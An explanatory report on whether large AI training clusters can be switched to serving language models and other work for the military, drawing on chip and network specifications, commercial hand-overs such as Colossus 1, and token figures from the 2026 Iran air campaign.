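# Whether large AI training clusters can be repurposed for military inference and analysis

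## What a training cluster is and what repurposing it would mean

A training cluster is a large group of AI chips wired together to train one model. The biggest clusters at the end of 2026 hold hundreds of thousands of chips and draw as much power as a mid-sized city. Private companies own most of them and built them to make and run commercial AI models. A government at war might want to use the same machines to run language models for staffs and analysts, process satellite images and intercepted signals, run simulations, and support cyber operations.

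How far a military could repurpose a training cluster depends on how fungible the machines are, meaning how easily operators can switch them to other work without losing much time or efficiency. An office computer can run almost any program, though slowly, but engineers design a training cluster around one kind of arithmetic, and only some military work consists of that arithmetic.

### The parts of a cluster

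The basic part of a training cluster is the accelerator, a chip that multiplies large grids of numbers very fast. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common kind, but Google and Amazon make their own, called the TPU and Trainium. Each accelerator has stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside its computing circuits. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* defines memory bandwidth as the maximum rate at which data can move between a chip's memory and its computing units, and adds that this rate matters most when a model handles long inputs or outputs. This is because a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to reread much of the model from memory, along with a record of the text so far, so it can generate text slowly even when its computing units have spare capacity.

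Ordinary processors (CPUs) serve as hosts for the accelerators. Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* describes a Chinese system with 384 accelerators and 192 CPUs, in which the CPUs schedule work, recover from faults, prepare data and manage the network. Nvidia's GB200 systems also have one CPU for every two accelerators.

Two networks connect the accelerators. The scale-up network links the chips within one server or rack, with eight in a standard server of Nvidia's H100 generation and 72 in a GB200 rack. The scale-out network joins the racks and reaches every chip in the cluster, but each chip can send data over it at most about a tenth as fast as over the scale-up network. Wiring at this scale is a large part of what the owner pays for. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Satya Nadella* that the company's Fairwater building in Atlanta has about five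 million network connections.

*Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025) estimates that a standard Fairwater site consists of two buildings. One draws about 300 megawatts and holds more than 150,000 GB200 GPUs. The other draws 48 megawatts, about a seventh of the site's power, and holds CPUs and storage, where an operator can keep the training data and checkpoints (saved copies of everything needed to continue a run). A military job that relies on ordinary processors, such as searching a large database, would therefore have much less computing capacity available than the site's total power suggests.

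The last component is the cluster's links to the outside. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put Microsoft's planned network between its AI regions at more than 300 terabits per second, with room to grow beyond 10 petabits per second. The network connects Microsoft's own sites so that several of them can work on one model. Its capacity is therefore weak evidence about ingest, the rate at which outside data such as drone video could come in.

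### Training, inference and who gets the machines

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, plus instructions for computing with them. Training sets the weights. The cluster feeds the model a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted each next token, calculates how to change every weight to reduce the error, and applies the changes. It repeats this many thousands of times. The cluster splits each batch across its chips and has to combine their results before the next step, so one slow or broken chip can hold up all the others.

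Inference means running a trained model, with its weights fixed, to get outputs. A request needs only the chips that hold one copy of the model, which may be a handful or a rack or two. Hundreds or thousands of copies can serve different users at once without exchanging data, so inference puts much less load on the scale-out network than training does.

Training and inference overlap in practice. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model generates rollouts, which are answers or sequences of actions that the system then scores and learns from. Generating a rollout is inference. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the later stages of training were using rapidly growing amounts of computing and did not need large amounts of it in one place. A cluster that spends much of its time on rollouts is already doing much of the work a military user would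 need.

A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models) divides its machines between final training runs, the many smaller experiments that precede them, and serving users. The split can change within a day. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported on Project Rainier, a group of Amazon sites in three states that Anthropic uses for its Claude models. Most of Rainier's chips did inference. Anthropic used some of them for training in the evening and paused those runs by day, when users came back. This describes one developer at one time, and the balance may have changed since. But Nadella said in Patel's interview that Microsoft likewise intended to use Fairwater for training, then for generating data, then for inference.

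The term "training cluster" describes how engineers built a site, but it doesn't reliably indicate what the site is being used for at a given time. A government that asked for a third of a cluster might displace a training run, experiments or paying customers.

### How large the largest are

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would supply the same raw speed. One H100 performs about two quadrillion 8-bit operations per second. The table lists the four largest sites by computing power in late 2026.

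| Site | Place | Owner of the chips | Users | H100-equivalents | Power for computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2 | Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus | New Albany, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |

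Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, at 769,000, is level with Prometheus for any practical purpose.

H100-equivalents measure speed at AI arithmetic, not the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a phase-by-phase record of the site's construction, lists about 440,000 newer Nvidia chips as 1.1 million H100-equivalents in the summer of 2026. New Carlisle uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, nearly 500,000 of them made up only 300,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. The site also needs about 50% more power than Abilene for each unit of computing, which is why it ranks second by power and third by speed. The figures exclude CPUs, because Epoch AI's *Methodology* restricts "compute" to the AI chips at a site, and they don't measure how fast a site would run a program that needs another kind of arithmetic.

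The power estimates are also imprecise. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts about 80% of them within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and an error of that size is enough to reverse the order of neighbouring rows. The ranking, dated 6 November, still had New Carlisle ahead of Colossus 2 on power. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so any such table is out of date within a few months.

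A site may also contain more than one cluster. Epoch AI groups buildings under one owner or operator that stand within roughly 10 kilometres of each other, whether or not a network joins them, and several users may share a site. The table is therefore best read as an upper limit on what one job could use in one place. Epoch AI finds that these data centers typically draw an average of 60–80% of their power capacity and attributes the gap to idle time and maintenance. It is unclear how much of this spare capacity would be available to a second user, since chips under repair can't run other work.

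All four sites are American. In China, Huawei has a large AI data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts its capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's. The Chinese government would have to combine many sites to get comparable computing capacity.

All four are also private. In the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 machines worldwide, industry's share of the computing power rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. A defense ministry that needs AI computing at this scale quickly will mostly have to get it from companies, but not necessarily from those that train frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI computing probably lies outside those developers, and puts OpenAI's total at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, not much more than Colossus 2 alone now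 holds. Ordinary cloud capacity would often be easier to rent. Training clusters differ in having so much hardware in one place, on one fast network, where an agreement with one or two companies could free it.

### Three things that "repurposing" can mean

People use the word for quite different undertakings, and they differ a great deal in difficulty.

The mildest form of repurposing is serving an existing model to military users. The developer loads a finished model onto machines that were training another one, without changing the hardware, and officers or analysts send it questions. Companies already make this kind of switch for commercial reasons. In May 2026, for example, SpaceXAI gave Anthropic access to its older Colossus 1 cluster to serve Claude subscribers.

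Running different software on the same chips is more demanding, such as programs that find vehicles in satellite images, transcribe intercepted calls, simulate the flow of air around a missile or search for passwords. Some of these programs are AI models and resemble what the cluster already runs, while others have little in common with it. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026), which announced the Colossus 1 agreement, described the machine as suited to training, inference, scientific simulation and high-performance computing in general. This is a seller's description, and it is much more reliable for inference than for simulation.

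Repurposing can also mean putting the whole site under government control, so that officials decide what runs there and who may enter. This is mainly a matter of law and contracts, and a complicated one. At Abilene, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, so an order to one company would also affect the other's business. A government that took over a cluster would still have to serve models or run other software on it, and would face the same technical limits as a paying customer. The rest of this report therefore deals mostly with those two uses, and discusses government control only where it affects the outcome, mainly in matters of secrecy.

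### Five tests

Five tests determine whether a military job could move to a training cluster, and the job has to pass all of them. Some failures are easier to fix than others. Programmers can write missing software and a government can change its own secrecy rules, but nobody can add circuits to a finished chip.

1. Do the chips suit the work? Accelerators are at their fastest with short, imprecise numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which are good enough for AI. Many physics simulations need double precision (FP64), which means 64-bit arithmetic, and a chip that is superb at the one may be mediocre at the other.

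2. Does the software exist? A program written for CPUs will not use an accelerator at all until somebody rewrites it, and a program written for Nvidia's chips will not run unchanged on the Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle. In a war, a year of rewriting may amount to a no.

3. Does the network suit it? A million separate images make a million separate jobs, which hardly need a network between racks. A weather model divides the atmosphere into blocks, and every block has to exchange results with its neighbours at every step.

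4. Can the data reach the site? An analyst's typed question is tiny, while a day of video from a fleet of drones is not. Distance matters less than one might expect. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues point out that the heaviest AI requests take several minutes to answer, so a few extra milliseconds on the line are irrelevant. That would not hold for a system steering an interceptor.

5. May secret data be processed there? A facility or computer system needs accreditation, an official approval to handle data at a given level of classification, and companies did not build these sites with that in mind. Meta's Prometheus is an extreme case: Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes a patchwork of conventional buildings, shared commercial facilities and weatherproof tents. The chips inside a tent may be ideal for an intelligence agency's work, and the agency may still have no lawful way to send them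 a single classified page.

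## Running language models on machines built for training

Serving a finished model to military users is the easiest and best-documented way to repurpose a training cluster. A training cluster can do this because of how a language model handles a request.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model handles a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the prompt, which is all available from the start, so the chip can fetch each weight from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens together. In the second, called decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on those before it, so the chip has to reread the weights for every token.

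According to its specifications, the H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and reads about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory, so it can do roughly 600 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. If each weight takes up one byte, the chip has to apply it to about 300 tokens to keep its arithmetic circuits busy, because each token requires only two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. The chip can process that many tokens together when it reads a long prompt, but when it generates a reply for a single user, it processes only one at a time.

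A model with 70 billion weights, which take up 70 gigabytes, just fits into the 80 gigabytes of memory on one H100. Reading a 2,000-token prompt (prefill) is limited by arithmetic speed and takes 280 trillion operations, or about 0.14 seconds. Writing a 2,000-token answer (decode) is limited by memory bandwidth, because the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes for each token. Each read takes 21 milliseconds, so the whole answer takes 42 seconds. Real systems are slower in both phases, but the gap between the phases remains.

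Operators recover most of the lost capacity by batching. The chip decodes for many users together, reading each weight once and applying it to everyone's next token. Batching is limited because the chip must store and read a separate record of the text so far, called the key-value cache, for each user. Longer documents need larger caches, so fewer users fit in memory. An intelligence staff that feeds in hundred-page reports may well run out of memory before it runs out of computing power.

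### Spreading one model over many chips

The largest models don't fit on one chip, or even on one server. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion weights, more than eight H100s can hold at one byte per weight. It is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 separate blocks of weights, called experts, and the model sends each token to only eight of them. This reduces the arithmetic but makes batching harder, because each expert receives on average one token in 32. To give every expert 300 tokens, the operator has to batch nearly 10,000.

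DeepSeek described its solution in a 2025 text, *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview*, which the blog deepseekaiinsights reposted. For decode, the company spread each copy of the model over 18 servers of eight chips each, so each of the 144 chips held only two of a layer's ordinary experts. For prefill, it used groups of four servers. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips.

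Over 24 hours at the end of February 2025, this system read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion, using an average of 227 servers (about 1,800 chips). Each prefill server read about 73,700 tokens per second, and each decode server wrote about 14,800. The text gives these as rates for a single H800, but they match the daily totals only as rates for a server of eight. The whole fleet wrote an average of about 93 million tokens per chip per day. More than half of the input repeated text that the system had already processed, so it loaded the stored results from disk instead of computing them again. A headquarters where many officers ask about the same orders and reports could save computing in the same way.

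Others could reproduce DeepSeek's results without its private software. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reported 22,300 output tokens per second per server using the open-source program SGLang on 12 servers, each with eight H100s, in a commercial cloud. This rate is higher than DeepSeek's, but the test used uniform 2,000-token prompts, which are easier to schedule than live traffic.

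### What the cluster uses and what stands idle

Inference keeps the accelerators, their memory and the scale-up network busy, and it makes some use of the scale-out network. In DeepSeek's arrangement, tokens travel between 18 servers at almost every layer, and prefill machines send each finished key-value cache to the decode machines. But the capacity to connect every group of servers to every other goes almost unused. A cluster of 220,000 chips divided this way would contain about 1,500 groups that exchanged very little data.

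Newer hardware reduces the traffic further. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) measured a larger DeepSeek model on several kinds of chip. In a GB300 rack, where the scale-up network joins 72 chips, all the traffic between experts can stay inside the rack. Servers with eight chips have to send part of it over the slower scale-out network, and they hit that network's limits much sooner. At a site full of 72-chip racks, most of the costly wiring between racks would therefore be little used during inference, which would waste the owner's money but not affect users.

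A cluster whose wide network is poor, or broken in places, can therefore still be a good place to run models.

### Training that already consists of inference

Training sites run inference during reinforcement learning, even if they have no outside users. The system has to generate new rollouts after each update because the old ones came from an earlier version of the model. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites measurements in which rollouts took about 70%, 85% and more than 90% of each training step's time.

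The share of training time spent generating rollouts depends heavily on the length of the answers. In the short first stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), it was 37% for a model with 8 billion weights and 23% for one with 30 billion. In the second stage, as the chains of reasoning grew longer, the shares were 81% and 87%. *History Rhymes* (2025) found 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model when answers could run to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% when they could run to 32,000 or more. Studies of small models found lower shares. *SRT* (2026) measured 65% on average across four training methods, *EfficientRollout* (2026) between 58% and 71%, and *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) at least 50%.

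These figures come from models far smaller than a frontier model, and they cover only reinforcement learning. Pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, involves no rollouts, so a cluster in the middle of a pre-training run is doing quite different work. But *SortedRL* (2026) predicts that rollouts will take up even more of the time spent on reinforcement learning as models work on tasks with many steps. It also notes that memory bandwidth is the main limit on rollouts, as it is in most systems that serve users, so both kinds of work load the same part of the chip.

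Live users may keep the machines busier than rollouts do, because a service with a queue of users can give a chip a new request as soon as it finishes one. During rollouts, the next training step usually can't start until every answer in the batch is complete. In one test in *EfficientRollout*, 99% of the answers in a batch were complete after 30 seconds, but the last took 123 seconds. *History Rhymes* found that the first chip to finish stood idle for about 76% of the rollout phase.

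Many reinforcement learning systems also switch the same chips between training and inference throughout a run. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, waking the inference software and copying the new weights into it took about five to ten seconds per step, judging by the totals for the first stage. That was on a handful of chips, and a frontier model would take longer. Rollouts show that the chips and core software are ready for inference. They have no outside users, though, so the operator still has to add logins, access controls and a guaranteed response time.

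### Operators that have switched

DeepSeek moved servers between inference and training every day. It used all of them for inference when demand was high during the day, then returned some to research and training when demand fell at night. The service used 278 servers at its peak and 227 on average, so roughly 410 chips, or about 18% of the peak, were available for other work on average. The company didn't say how long each switch took, but a daily cycle only makes sense if switching takes much less than a day. Amazon's Project Rainier has followed the same daily pattern for Anthropic on a far larger scale.

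In both cases the same developer kept using the machines. A government would more often be asking one organisation to hand a site to another, and the best precedent for that is Colossus 1 in Memphis. On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all of the site's capacity, more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, "within the month". It said the capacity would serve subscribers to its Claude Pro and Claude Max plans, which is inference, and it raised several usage limits the same day.

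The speed of delivery is less certain. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what the two companies told the American securities regulator. SpaceX's June prospectus described capacity growing through May and June at a reduced fee, with a full price of $1.25 billion a month. By then the deal covered about 325,000 GPUs across Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. In the third quarter, SpaceX received about $1.68 billion a month from a customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. That is more than the full June price, so the capacity agreed by June was probably in use by then, although the companies had also expanded the deal since June. Anthropic expected delivery of the expanded total in December. A completion date for Colossus 1 alone doesn't appear to be public. The evidence fits a hand-over of one to two months.

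The site was also unusually easy to give up. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that the company had already moved its training to Colossus 2, as Ji reported in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Accounts differ on why so much of Colossus 1 was free:

- Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that blames the network. SpaceX had wanted to join the site to two others more than ten miles away, and ran into delays on the links, ageing equipment and a mix of chip generations.

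- Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* follows analysts at Mirae Asset Securities, who put the mix at about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. The article connects this mix, in which slow chips hold up fast ones during training, to a report that SpaceX was getting only 11% of the theoretical performance out of its chips.

- Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* quotes an analyst who says that SpaceX's own chatbot, Grok, never attracted enough users to fill the site. It adds that nobody outside the company knows how much of the 11% figure reflects poor efficiency and how much reflects a lack of demand.

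The explanations are compatible, and the first two support the technical argument. Slow links between sites and mismatched chips are serious problems for training but matter much less for inference, because an operator can run one copy of a model on a group of H100s and another on a rack of GB200s, and neither has to wait for the other. If the reports are right, Anthropic was able to serve its customers from the site that had worked worst for SpaceX's training.

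The Colossus 1 deal is a limited precedent for wartime. SpaceX gave up machines that it wasn't fully using, so the deal is little evidence of how disruptive it would be to clear a busy cluster. Anthropic also already ran Claude on Nvidia GPUs and had a large public service to connect the machines to. A defense ministry with a model that had never run on those chips, or with no service of its own, would have needed longer to put the cluster to use.

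Contract terms may now delay repurposing longer than the technical work would. SpaceX told the regulator in June that it could "easily" redeploy the capacity to other customers if the agreements ended, and that either side could leave on 90 days' notice. Under the terms in Anthropic's October filing, neither side can give notice before January 2027. A government that relied on the ordinary exit clause would therefore wait until at least April 2027, although engineers could probably switch the capacity over in weeks.

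Microsoft makes the broadest claim about flexibility. CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* reports that Satya Nadella told analysts in October 2025 that the company was "building out a very fungible fleet" for pre-training, reinforcement learning and other uses. He was speaking to investors who worried about overspending, and a flexible data center is a safer investment than a single-purpose one. Microsoft's use of its sites is consistent with his statement, but the company reported no test of how fast it can switch a site from one use to another. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said on the same call that demand had exceeded capacity for many quarters. Military work would therefore have to displace other work, even if the fleet is flexible.

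### The steps of a conversion

If the operator of a training cluster agrees to serve a finished model to military users, engineers have to complete five tasks. The documented times for these tasks range from seconds to weeks.

1. Clear the machines. The operator saves and stops the training jobs, or moves existing customers elsewhere. In reinforcement learning there is usually a natural break soon: *SortedRL* puts one round of rollouts for a 32-billion-weight model at 15 to 20 minutes. Customers take longer to move. Users of several Grok models complained in May 2026 that they had less than two weeks' notice before the service ended. The software developer Simon Willison asked whether those models had been running on Colossus 1, but the connection is unconfirmed.

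2. Load the weights. DeepSeek reported that its storage system could read 6.6 tebibytes per second with 180 servers. At that speed, a thousand copies of a 700-gigabyte model would load in about a minute and a half. Most sites probably have slower storage, and the operator first has to bring one copy of the model to the site, but this step should rarely take more than hours.

3. Install the serving software and tune it. This is where the time varies most. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, Shan and colleagues found that two open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, ran it on Nvidia's recent chips the same day. On AMD's MI355X, the model at first produced only one or two tokens per second for each user, slower than a person reads. AMD's engineers made it more than 100 times faster, but needed about a month. Even on Nvidia's B200, software changes raised output from 300,000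 tokens per second per megawatt to nearly 500,000 in six weeks.

4. Route the requests. The operator divides the machines between prefill and decode and spreads the users so that no chip becomes a bottleneck. DeepSeek runs separate balancing programs for the two phases and a third for the experts. If a service already exists, the new machines simply join it. If not, somebody has to build the accounts, access controls and monitoring first, and there is no documented time for a military case.

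5. Test the answers. A faulty installation doesn't always crash. Nvidia's own serving program, TensorRT-LLM, contained a check that stopped it from running the larger V4 model. Engineers removed the check without fixing the cause, and Shan and colleagues found that for more than a week the default settings produced corrupted text with no error message. An operator can catch such faults by putting the same questions to an installation that is known to work and comparing the answers, which is tedious but quick.

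Steps 2 and 4 are quick for an operator that already runs a service, and step 3 is quick if the model has already run on the same kind of chip. DeepSeek's routine suggests that a switch within a day is realistic under those conditions. Getting a new model to run well on unfamiliar chips takes weeks, even for expert engineers. A government could best prepare by choosing the model in advance and running it at small scale on each type of chip the government might borrow.

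### Chips built for only one of the two jobs

All of this assumes that the same chips can both train and serve models, but manufacturers have started to make separate chips for each. In April 2026 Google presented its eighth-generation TPUs as two products, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. Nvidia has also split the two stages of inference, prefill and decode, between different chips. In September 2025 it announced the Rubin CPX for prefill, which has cheaper and slower memory because prefill depends mostly on arithmetic. That December it licensed technology from Groq, whose chips suit decode because they keep the weights in small but extremely fast memory next to the computing circuits. In March 2026 it presented racks of Groq-based chips to work beside its ordinary GPUs.

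A government that borrows a training cluster can use it for inference, because a training chip has everything that inference requires. Each token costs more than it would on a chip built for inference, but a military user in a hurry would usually accept that. Designers also have to keep training chips capable of inference as long as reinforcement learning spends most of its time on rollouts, unless they place separate inference chips at the same site. Switching from inference to training is harder, because training needs memory for the weights and for several times as much working data, plus a network across the whole cluster. A chip made only for prefill or decode lacks some of this and can't take over a training run.

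Specialised chips make it harder to adapt a site to a different mix of requests. DeepSeek's daily figures imply that about 95 of its servers were doing prefill and 131 decode. Because the servers were identical, the company could change that division in software. An operator with separate chips for each phase fixes the division when it buys them. Analysts who condense long reports into a paragraph need much more prefill than people who chat, so if they used a site equipped for a chatbot, it could run short of prefill capacity while its decode chips sat half idle.

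The variety of chips also limits which sites can run a particular model. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, so it could use almost any large American cluster. A government whose model runs only on Nvidia's chips could not quickly use New Carlisle, the largest Trainium site. In the clusters of late 2026, which consist largely of general-purpose chips from 2022 to 2025, software incompatibility is a bigger obstacle to inference than specialised hardware. That could change from 2027, as newer chip designs fill more of the sites.

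## How much computing the 2026 Iran war used

The Iran war of 2026 produced the first detailed public figures on how much a military uses language models in war. In Operation Epic Fury, a 38-day air campaign that began in February, American forces struck about 13,000 targets. Military staff planned and coordinated strikes with the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon.

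CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a program that puts drone video, satellite images, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly forces on one map. An officer can select a target on the map, compare the aircraft or weapons that could reach it, and order the strike. One layer of the system uses language models to answer questions, work through documents, and look for patterns in the thousands of objects that separate image-recognition models detect. During the campaign, that layer ran on Anthropic's Claude.

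### The published figures

The main figures come from a Pentagon spokesperson and appear in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Daily use reached about 20 billion tokens at one point. Peak daily use had risen by 4,425%, to about 45 times its earlier level, so the earlier peak must have been about 440 million tokens. Classified use of Maven rose by 89% from one month to the next, and unclassified use rose by 38%.

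A later WIRED report, quoted in Slashdot's *The Army Is Burning Through Its AI Tokens*, gives 20 billion tokens as the rate for every day of the campaign, but the spokesperson described that figure as a peak. Breaking Defense explains tokens as individual mathematical operations. The Pentagon can't have been counting those, because a single H100 performs 20 billion of them in about ten microseconds.

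Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has given figures that don't obviously match. (He still runs the office, which is now called the Super Intelligence Office, according to Vincent (2026), *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.) DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation* reports that he told a conference the campaign involved 894 million tokens a day "in agentic workflows", where the model carries out a series of steps by itself instead of answering one question. That is less than a twentieth of the 20 billion peak. It is probably an average over many days for one kind of use, while the 20 billion covers all uses on the busiest day.

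Stanley (2026) told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that "daily AI data consumption" had risen eightfold and the number of users fourfold. "Data consumption" could mean average daily tokens or the volume of images and records that the software took in. If it means tokens, an eightfold rise in the average is consistent with a 45-fold rise in the peak, provided that use came in bursts. The spokesperson didn't define "usage", so the 89% may measure something else, such as log-ins or active users.

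The user numbers conflict too. Stanley's statement from May puts Maven's users at over 50,000. But *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, as saying that Maven already had about 50,000 users in January and passed 100,000 by September. The fourfold rise therefore can't refer to registered Maven accounts, but it may refer to daily users.

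On any of these readings, token use grew much faster than the number of users. If the number of users rose fourfold and the peak rose 45-fold, each user's share of the peak rose about elevenfold. Twenty billion tokens across 50,000 accounts is an average of 400,000 each, more than the 250,000 that Breaking Defense gives for a heavy individual user of a paid commercial service. People would struggle to reach that average by typing questions, so much of the peak probably came from software that feeds long documents to the model or calls it repeatedly.

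### From tokens to chips

According to deepseekaiinsights, DeepSeek processed 776 billion input and output tokens in a day on an average of 1,814 H800 GPUs, or about 428 million tokens per GPU. At that rate, the Pentagon would need 47 GPUs for its peak day, which would fit in six servers.

A military user might not be able to reuse as much stored input as DeepSeek did. Without the 342 billion input tokens that came from storage, DeepSeek processed 239 million tokens per GPU, and at that rate the military would need 84 GPUs. If the Pentagon counted only the text that the models wrote, and the ratio of prompts to written text was the same as DeepSeek's, it would need 216 GPUs.

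Other measurements are in the same range. At the speeds LMSYS measured, including 52,300 tokens read per second per server, the peak day would keep just under six servers busy if the mix of reading and writing matched DeepSeek's. The B200 rate Shan and colleagues reported for DeepSeek's larger V4 model (1.6 trillion weights) implies about 210 GPUs and slightly less than half a megawatt, compared with the more than 300 megawatts Colossus 1 has.

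Claude may need more computing to run than either DeepSeek model, and a military service may batch its requests inefficiently. Multiplying the first two estimates by 30 to allow generously for both gives 1,400 to 2,500 GPUs.

Token prices give a rough upper limit on the number of GPUs the Pentagon used on its peak day. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that 60.2 trillion tokens would cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, or about $15 per million. At that rate, the Pentagon's peak day would cost about $300,000, enough to rent about 6,200 GPUs for the day at the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed. List prices normally cover profit, research and idle hours as well as chips, so the actual number of GPUs should be lower, unless Anthropic sells below cost or the Pentagon used a much more expensive mix of requests.

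| Assumption for the peak day | GPUs | Share of Colossus 1's 220,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek's average rate | 47 | 0.02% |
| The same, without stored input | 84 | 0.04% |
| All 20 billion tokens are output | 216 | 0.1% |
| First two estimates times 30 | 1,400–2,500 | 0.6–1.1% |
| Whole list price spent on renting chips | 6,200 | 2.8% |

If all 38 days of the campaign had matched the peak, Maven would have used 760 billion tokens in total, slightly fewer than DeepSeek handled in one day in February 2025.

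### How far the estimate could be wrong

The estimate's largest gap is computing that isn't measured in tokens. Maven's image-recognition models search live satellite and drone feeds for possible targets, and CSIS cites reporting that the American command for the Middle East connected 179 data sources to Maven in 2024. This work may well have used more computing than the language models did, but no public figure exists for it, so the estimate covers only the language models.

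The number of GPUs needed also depends on when the work arrives during the day. A staff that plans the next day's strikes every evening needs enough chips for the evening, even though they sit idle for the rest of the day. On the pessimistic assumption that all 20 billion tokens arrived within four hours, the requirement would rise sixfold, from 84 GPUs to about 500. Applying the factor of 30, which is also pessimistic, would raise it to 15,000, or 7% of Colossus 1.

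Maven has also changed models since the campaign, after the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the switch came months before September. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that users liked the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok "way faster" than both. Faster replies don't necessarily use less computing, because operators can speed them up by batching fewer users together, which takes more chips per token.

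### Why the Pentagon still ran short

Stanley described computing capacity as a bottleneck, which seems odd if a few hundred or a few thousand GPUs were enough for the language models. He told the same conference that his biggest fear was "really not the adversary" but whether the department could keep up with its own users' demand.

The most likely explanation is that the Pentagon was short of capacity on classified networks. *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes such a shortage. American agencies run their classified models mainly on separate Amazon data centers, which had too few of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. The newest versions of ChatGPT needed those chips, so the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and others had trouble testing or using them. The White House let the NSA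 keep using Anthropic's Mythos model, which could also run on older hardware. According to the article, the shortage was especially severe for the Pentagon and the agencies because they hadn't budgeted enough for suitable buildings in earlier years.

Officials' remarks also support this. Stanley listed approvals to operate software and connect it to military networks, alongside computing capacity, as obstacles to putting advanced models on classified systems. In September he said that going from a first call for proposals to an approval to operate could take 18 months, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. Mazol told Harper's audience that the department's problem differed from industry's because "we need secure compute".

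Money also limited the use of unclassified systems. TechRadar's *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage* reports that the Army gave its staff unlimited use of Ask Sage, a commercial AI service, then reinstated limits after the tokens ran out by mid-June. One annual pack contained 100 million tokens. A single H800 GPU in DeepSeek's service processed that many in under six hours, so the Army had evidently run out of purchased tokens, not machines.

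This explanation is uncertain. Commercial chips were scarce too. The New York Times report mentions outages at Anthropic and rationing at busy hours. Stanley said that the department needed more capacity at every level of classification, and his remarks may have included image recognition. He was also arguing for new spending, including on AI Arsenal, a plan for government-owned data centers. But nothing in the token figures suggests that the war came close to exhausting the country's supply of chips.

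### What would raise demand a thousandfold

Demand at a thousand times the peak would be 20 trillion tokens a day. Processing that many at DeepSeek's rate would take 47,000 GPUs, about a fifth of Colossus 1. Excluding stored input and applying the factor of 30 raises the requirement to 2.5 million GPUs, more than any single site holds. Demand on this scale would make a training cluster worth borrowing even if it ran only language models.

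A war with China is the most common reason for expecting a thousandfold increase in computing. Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), a think tank's summary of its proposal for a reserve of commercial computing, argues that such a war would need far more computing than the Pentagon plans for, but doesn't estimate how much more. The number of targets is a poor explanation for a thousandfold increase. American forces struck an average of about 340 targets a day in Iran, so if computing grew in proportion to targets, they would have to strike 340,000 a day. Stanley wants the department to prepare for wars of 90 to 180 days, but a longer war mostly uses the same chips for longer and doesn't by itself raise the number needed on a given day.

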